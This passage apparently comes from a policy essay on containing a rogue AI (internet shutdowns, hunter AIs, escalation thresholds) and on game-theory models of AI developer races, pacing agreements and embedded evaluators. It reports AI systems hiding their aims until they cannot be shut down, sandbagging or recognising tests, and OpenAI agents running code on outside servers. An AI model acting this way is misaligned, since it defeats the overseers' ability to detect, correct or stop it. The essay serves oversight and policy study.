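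Shutting down the internet could stop an AI from spreading and prevent its copies from coordinating. The United States could try to disable the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need simultaneous control of most of the world's largest network companies, many of them foreign. It could also target the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This would be easier because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's central servers have headquarters in the United States. However, the directory exists for people's convenience, so an AI might manage without it.

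Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but there are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks disabling the most important ones could disrupt most traffic but would not completely isolate the AI. People would also have to search for the AI without the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the hostile AI. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising, but nobody has built them, and a hunter strong enough to win might be hard to control. Using one superintelligence to guard another raises a similar problem. The hunter could use whole data centres, though, while the hostile AI would have to find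 computing power where it could. Gruetzemacher would use such tools after containment, because the tools can't cut off infrastructure quickly.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide. His argument is convincing as a case against relying only on an improvised global response, but he deliberately excluded local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. These measures could work much better if countries agreed on them before a crisis.

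### Who gives the order, and on what evidence?

RAND ran four exercises, beginning in spring 2025, to test how officials might respond to an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes how participants, including current and former officials, played members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

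The best response depended on who was behind the attack. Participants thought that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and might require military preparations around Taiwan, but that if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. It would be hard to do both, so misidentifying the attacker could make China an enemy when they needed its help.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of important infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But participants thought the government was poorly prepared to shut down dangerous machines selectively and would need help from the companies that made and ran them. Participants wanted a list of what to unplug, communications that an AI couldn't compromise, and a channel to China that officials had set up beforehand.

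Four exercises can't show what a real government would do. They probably made the decision too easy, since the organisers eventually told everyone that an AI was responsible. Real officials might have to act on a disputed report from a company with reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that even wars between smaller powers could make it harder to notice that an AI was out of control, identify the cause and intervene, though they call this part of their analysis speculative.

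Some governments may not have the power to act. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). According to TIME, the think tank proposed letting officials make technology companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency. The British government does plan for loss of control. A minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) confirmed that its AI risk register includes such scenarios, though listing them there doesn't give anyone the authority to switch off a data centre.

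In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in industry, which has no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming and deception, so that organisations can agree on their response before an AI crosses a threshold.

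For class 2, Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He accepts that such evidence may not arrive in time, and that infrastructure operators might need standing orders to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge. That rule would help if an AI had cut off the government, but a storm that brought down the phone lines might also trigger a shutdown.

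### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm at class 0 might cost a company a day's work. At class 2, it could kill a great many people for nothing. If officials wanted only to minimise expected deaths, they would order a shutdown when

p × e × L > S,

where p is the chance that the AI will otherwise cause a catastrophe, e is the chance that the shutdown prevents it, L is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and S is the number the shutdown would kill.

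Suppose an AI has a probability p of killing all eight billion people, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing this but would itself kill ten million. The shutdown would be worth ordering if p were above 0.25%. If it had only a 5% chance of working and would kill 500 million, p would have to be above 125%, which is impossible, so no evidence could justify it. These numbers are invented, but they show that officials need to know what a shutdown would do as well as how dangerous the AI is. Vermeer's results suggest that nobody knows what the most extreme measures would do.

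The first set of numbers would justify killing ten million people on evidence that was 99% likely to be wrong. Few leaders would do that, with good reason. Such a small probability is nearly impossible to estimate, and someone could fake the evidence to provoke a shutdown. Officials can often take a smaller step while they look for better evidence. After a mistaken shutdown, the next leader might ignore a real alarm.

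Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response when the incident does more damage than the response would. This guards well against overreaction, but it would be disastrous if officials counted only damage that had already happened, because an AI preparing to seize power might do almost no damage until it was too late to stop it. Officials would have to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm the shutdown was likely to prevent.

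### Would a superintelligence show itself?

A superintelligence that wanted power would have good reason to hide its aims until nobody could shut it down, as Agent-5 and Sable do. People would then not use an emergency plan until it could no longer work. This is the most serious objection to relying on emergency response, and it would still apply with better shutdown switches.

However, an AI might have to act before it was ready. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an early misaligned AI can't safely build a more capable successor unless it first works out how to align that successor with its own goals. If it can't, it may flee instead. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. An AI could also misjudge its chances. Or it could cause an emergency while pursuing something much smaller than world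 domination, as OpenAI's agents did.

Emergency response is therefore most useful against AI that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent, such as Sable when it first escapes.

### Making fewer cases irreversible

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, by RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, suggests building defences on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. One example is the one-time pad, a code that combines a message with a secret random key of the same length. The coded version of a ten-bit message could stand for any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages, and nothing in it would show even a superintelligence which is right.

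The AI could still try to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose making this harder by requiring several people to approve important actions. They aim to force the AI into slower and less certain methods, which would give people more time and more chances to notice, but they don't expect perfect security.

Gruetzemacher applies the idea to infrastructure. Robots would need regular authorisation from people, enforced by hardware that software couldn't override. Power stations would have manual shutdown controls that nobody could disable over a network, and two people would have to be physically present to restart a station. Regulators could also monitor equipment that can be used to engineer dangerous organisms. Each measure could make some otherwise irreversible situations reversible, though at great cost.

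*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against people who misused one. With such defences, even freely downloadable AI would no longer threaten human survival. But protecting a whole society is far harder than protecting a message with a one-time pad. People would have to secure millions of machines, many of them old, and an AI could look for the weakest. Hardware rules for robots would also do little good if some countries ignored them.

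Limiting in advance what each AI can do is more modest and more practical. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and checking whether a failure could spread to other systems. For example, an AI that schedules repairs at a power station needs to read the station's sensors but not operate its switches. Stix and colleagues expect competition to erode these limits over time, because companies and governments will gain by giving AI more freedom.

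Preparation can also make shutdowns less deadly. Gruetzemacher recommends food reserves, backup power and more secure supplies of medicine, which would also be useful in wars and natural disasters. In the calculation above, reducing a shutdown's death toll from 500 million to ten million would lower the required value of p from an impossible 125% to 2.5%, even if the shutdown still had only a 5% chance of working.

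None of this requires developers to slow down, which Gruetzemacher considers a major political advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it down. But rebuilding a power grid or stockpiling food for a country takes years, and faster AI progress leaves less time for it.

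Gruetzemacher also hopes that preparation will deter a hostile AI. A takeover would look less attractive to the AI if people could shut down its infrastructure and survive doing so. Deterrence works only if the AI believes that leaders would give the order, and it does not prevent accidents. The AI might also wait until it was stronger, though the delay would still help people if they used the time to discover its aims or replace it.

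## A mathematical model of the race between developers

Emergency plans take years to prepare, and developers who fear a competitor, like those in *AI 2027*, may not wait that long. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race as a simple mathematical game, which researchers are still extending.

In the game, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely, regardless of the losers' precautions.

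Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### How much safety can the leader afford?

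Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues state the result without working through it, but the argument takes only a few steps:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To win, the follower must make up the gap in capability by taking more risk, so its own safety has to be below s − Δ.
2. If the follower does undercut the leader, it will stay as close to s − Δ as it can. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also what undercutting is worth to it.
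3. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and this is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
4. The follower therefore accepts defeat if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
5. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, for an expected payoff of just under 0.1. Accepting defeat gives it 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it has nothing to gain by cutting its safety further. If enmity were only 0.2, the leader could keep its safety at 0.5.

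A more careful leader would lose. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, for example, the follower could win with just under 0.5, which is much better for it than the 0.3 it would get from losing. The leader would then reduce its precautions to regain the lead, the follower would reduce its precautions again, and this would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.2.

Both teams do worse in this outcome than they would if both took full precautions. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 instead of 1, and the follower's is 0.1 instead of 0.5. But if both were fully safe, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.9, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.9 instead of 0.5.

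### The average risk

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. When μ is large, capability matters much more than skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a tenth of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

For two teams, the gap Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are the most common. The risk is 1 − Δ/e when the gap is smaller than e, and zero when it is larger. If e is no greater than μ, the average risk is

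∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, this comes to about 42%. Reducing enmity to 0.2 lowers it to about 19%.

### More teams and more information

The same calculation is possible for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. A team may know its budget and staff but not its capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is. The table gives the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

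| Weight of capability (μ) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Suppose two fully safe teams know nothing about their capabilities, and μ = 1. If one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to about 60%, which doesn't justify the extra risk. But if it knows that it is 0.05 behind, the same cut guarantees a win. The cases where a team learns that it is far ahead don't offset this danger, because a fully safe team can't become any safer.

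Giving capability more weight (a larger μ) always lowers the risk, because teams then gain less by cutting corners on safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. But adding teams can lower it when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against fewer.

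This result is not a case for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for an agreement. Their game also doesn't include agreements, so it leaves out the main benefit of knowing what a rival is doing.

### A disaster far worse than losing

The disaster in this game already ruins the winner along with everyone else. But many people would say that human extinction is far worse than coming second, and a payoff of 0 seems too mild for it. Suppose a disaster is instead worth −C to every team. Repeating the steps above gives

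s = Δ(1 + C)/e,

again capped at 1. This is the original result with enmity divided by 1 + C. If a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, a leader who is 0.1 ahead can afford complete safety, and the average risk for two teams falls from 42% to about 10%. Two governments that detest each other could therefore count as having low enmity, provided they both fear extinction much more than defeat.

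*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each player decides when to deploy AI that could ruin everyone. The harm from ruin falls on a player whether it deploys or waits, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Making the disaster worse therefore deters no one and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

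Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) report a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

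The cancellation is exact only if a player's choice has no effect on the chance of ruin. If ruin is 100 times as bad as winning is good, a company that can lower the chance of ruin from 20% to 19% by holding back gains as much from doing so as it would from winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a follower that undercuts the leader raises the chance of disaster by Δ, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal. Tan's argument fits a race with many developers, where one company's restraint changes little, but is weaker for a race between two.

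### Two kinds of coordination problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than if both did. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too, but prefers to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will turn up.

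*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, shows that the same race can be either game, depending on the chance of disaster. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9. If both developers build superintelligence, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Outcome for one developer | If the chance of disaster is 5% | If the chance of disaster is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
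| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, building is better whether the rival holds off (0.5 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.4), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at the probability where building alone has an expected payoff of zero. If a disaster is D times as bad as winning is good, that probability is 1/(1 + D), or 10% here. It doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose.

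In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs enforcement because each side wants to cheat. In a stag hunt, it mainly needs assurance, because neither side wants to build if it is confident that the other won't. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused, which sounds like a stag hunt.

However, the post assumes that building alone is as dangerous as racing. A developer without rivals could take its time. If that reduced its risk from 20% to 5%, building alone would be worth 0.5 to it, and it would be tempted to break the agreement. The players may also disagree about the risk. If one of them believes the risk is 5%, it will build whatever the other does, and a rival that believes the risk is 20% will then build too.

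### Racing with some precautions

In the original game, a team can abandon every precaution, and a team with a tiny lead abandons nearly all of them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a simpler choice. A state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe but slows it down, or races with a safety of 0.85, which means a 15% risk. The paper bases this risk loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

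In the model, two equally capable states that see no value in coming second both race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, either outcome is possible, as in a stag hunt. These thresholds apply when the outcome of the race is fairly predictable. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then does less to secure victory.

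Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If the stronger state has a 95% chance of winning when both race, it pauses whatever the weaker state does. The weaker state still races, because the pause gives it a better chance of winning, unless it thinks a disaster is about four times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, polls and government summits that leaders increasingly fear losing control. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any leader's fear has passed one of the model's thresholds. The model also makes the strong assumption that a pause removes all the risk.

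A minimum safety standard can lead the winning team to be safer than the standard requires. Suppose a law requires both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' game to have a safety of at least 0.85. A leader who is 0.1 ahead can then choose 0.95, because the follower isn't allowed to cut safety far enough to overtake. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 5%. This works only if somebody can measure safety and enforce the minimum, and nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of a superintelligence.

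### Penalties and prize-sharing

Penalties change what winning is worth. Suppose the winner has to pay a fine F if its AI causes a disaster. The follower now gets (s − Δ) − (1 − s + Δ)F by undercutting the leader, and still gets (1 − e)s by accepting defeat. The leader can therefore afford a safety of

s = (Δ + F + ΔF)/(e + F).

In the example with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, a fine half as large as the prize raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.65. Complete safety would require a fine four times as large as the prize, which is more than most companies could pay.

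Nobody could collect such a fine after human extinction. Tan replies that a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of liability should still deter it. This is reasonable for moderate risks, but liability would do little to deter a developer that expects either success or extinction. A regulator could avoid the problem by fining the winner for missing precautions before anything goes wrong. If the fine were F times the missing safety, 1 − s, the game would have the same result.

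Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less of a loss. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 game to study a promise, made in advance, that the winner will give away part of an enormous profit. In the game, this promise works much like lower enmity. It has to be credible, though, and a company that controlled a superintelligence might be hard to hold to a contract.

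### Races that last

Real developers make their choices repeatedly and can react to one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) presented an early model of a race over many rounds. In the model, teams that skip precautions save money and move faster, but risk a setback that only they suffer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar race between two companies for a prize of 100 points. As *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains, unsafe development earns more in every round, and only the winner can suffer a setback. Two companies that always develop safely earn about 59 points each. If one switched to unsafe development in every round, it would earn 121.6 points without a setback, so switching raises its expected score unless the chance of a setback is above about 51.5%. Above about 92%, safe development is better even against an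 unsafe rival. However, the model is a poor description of losing control of a superintelligence because the setback spares the loser.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that share the danger of a disaster. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can either race or pace themselves by going no faster than safety research.

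Suppose each firm's profit growth is 10 percentage points a year higher when both race than when both pace, and a firm whose rival is racing gains 20 points by racing too. If getting ahead of safety carries a constant disaster risk of less than 10% a year, pacing can't last, because both firms do better when both race. Between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both stable, because each firm would rather they both pace but will race if its rival does. Above 20%, only pacing is stable.

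In the middle range, firms hold back because a rival may respond to cheating by racing too. This threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. If rivals see a new model only after six months, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead of three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't rule out a race on its own.

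But more openness isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Quick detection makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow. But with quick detection, a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

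In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. The firms can still agree to stop at the same moment if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race until a disaster occurs. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a large improvement would strengthen, at least where trust is this low and a stop is permanent.

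### Sharing what the teams learn

In the 2013 game, a team can achieve safety immediately if it is willing to fall behind. In reality, safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, they have half as long to use it for safety research before they face a more dangerous one.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which safety knowledge builds up over time. Three companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, get from automated coding to superhuman research in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the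 comparisons between cases are more informative than the percentages.

Companies respond to better safety research by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If the research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

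Gan calculates that if every company immediately published its discoveries about capability, all of them would slow down to the best joint pace, because none could get ahead by going faster. But in Armstrong and colleagues' game, two teams that know they are exactly equal take no precautions, since Δ is 0. The results differ because Gan's companies keep sharing throughout the race, whereas the equal teams can still get ahead by skipping precautions. A single exchange of secrets before a race could therefore make it more dangerous. Gan adds that real publications come late and leave things out, and that foreign competitors would read them too.

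More competitors raise the risk in this model, as they usually do in the original one. The risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If only one of three companies adopts the best joint pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what a rule for all three would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company slowing down first. According to UChicago News, they find that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner. With three companies, the other two slow down if the winner's prize is more than three times what each company would earn anyway, and speed up if it is less.

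## Pacing the frontier: the 2026 proposal for coordination between AI companies

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves only 27% of what a common rule for all three companies would. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for common rules of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, which he calls pacing, so that they have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He doesn't ask them to stop training models.

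Amodei had changed his mind since January, when he thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would keep developing AI anyway, as Puel recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (2026).

### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei's first reason is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim, though METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times. He adds that the same thing is starting to happen across the industry. The evidence for that is weaker, since Google DeepMind reported a steady rate of progress in October.

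His other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He thinks agents with the same misalignment but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

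OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, which is far short of taking over the internet. The agents themselves ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off. To survive a shutdown, a swarm of agents would have to move to other computers or leave behind software that worked without it. Criminals already use such software to run botnets of hundreds of thousands of machines, so very expensive damage by 2027 is more plausible than control of the whole internet.

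Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

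### Three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
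3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, and Altman pledged the same kind of access at OpenAI. Their support required little of them at that point, because the first step lets evaluators watch a company without slowing its AI development.

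On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page voluntary pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

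The third step has barely begun. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

### Access and the freedom to report

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and how staff respond to warnings, which a test of the model can't reveal. In July most of OpenAI's agents ran on a research model that the company never planned to release, so a pre-release test would have missed it.

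In October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work at its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove some confidential information. METR may then disclose that information was removed at Anthropic's request and whether its findings depended on that information. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

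OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team of six has four months and will see selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.

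Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This is better than silence, but the restriction could still keep important facts out of a report. In June, OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after an alert. If an employee told Apollo about a similar decision that no document recorded, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

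### What METR could and couldn't establish

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). On 20 October, METR published a review of this assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Under older terms, its reviewers had the internal version of the report but not an employee's access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing from it.

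Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

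It is easier to show that a model has limited capability than that it has good aims. Evaluators can give a model a difficult task and see whether it fails, although it might fail on purpose. They can only infer its aims from evidence such as its behaviour, and good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", based on evidence that includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, and tests of the new models.

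A badly misaligned model with a 30% chance of passing each of three independent checks would pass all three less than 3% of the time. But if it passed one by recognising that it was a test, it would probably recognise the others too, and its chance of passing all three could stay close to 30%. Anthropic lists this awareness of being tested among the limitations of its report.

METR's agreement is therefore reassuring only for a while. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough harm, it will rise as they become more capable, unless safeguards and alignment also improve. This is a better argument for pacing than the botnet forecast, because it doesn't depend on a date.

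METR's reviews of automated research show what private information can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

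Evaluators' warnings can also be correct but have little effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. METR published the study before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

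### Can evaluators be independent?

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf worries that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one.

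*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The problem extends beyond METR. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, now one of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

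METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's report is some evidence against capture. Its lack of authority is a more serious problem. METR can't make Anthropic delay a model, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Government evaluators could have real authority, but they would face the same pay gap and need people with the same scarce skills.

Karpf objects more broadly to the industry writing its own rules. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the details, but not to reject evaluators, because a rule that benefits Anthropic can also make OpenAI safer.

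### A limit needs a measure

A limit on progress is enforceable only if somebody can measure progress. Suppose a law allowed companies to improve their models at up to 1.5 times the pace of 2024–25. METR's central estimate put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval extends down to 1.5, Anthropic could argue that it had obeyed the law.

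Benchmarks also stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. According to ai.rud.is, this has already happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Regulators could measure computing power more easily, but limiting it would not restrict better algorithms, which AI researchers would be working on.

A rule could instead let companies go as fast as they liked, provided that evaluators first confirmed each new model was safe. This fits Amodei's description of pacing and avoids having to measure speed. How much the rule slowed companies down would depend on the standard of proof. In August, Anthropic would have passed if the standard had been METR's best guess, but not if it had been confidence that Anthropic's models weren't misaligned.

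In his November essay, Amodei calls for both a general system of pacing and separate speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Separating them makes sense because a company's current model could pass every test while the company hands its research over to AI too quickly for anyone to check the next model.

### Assurance and antitrust law

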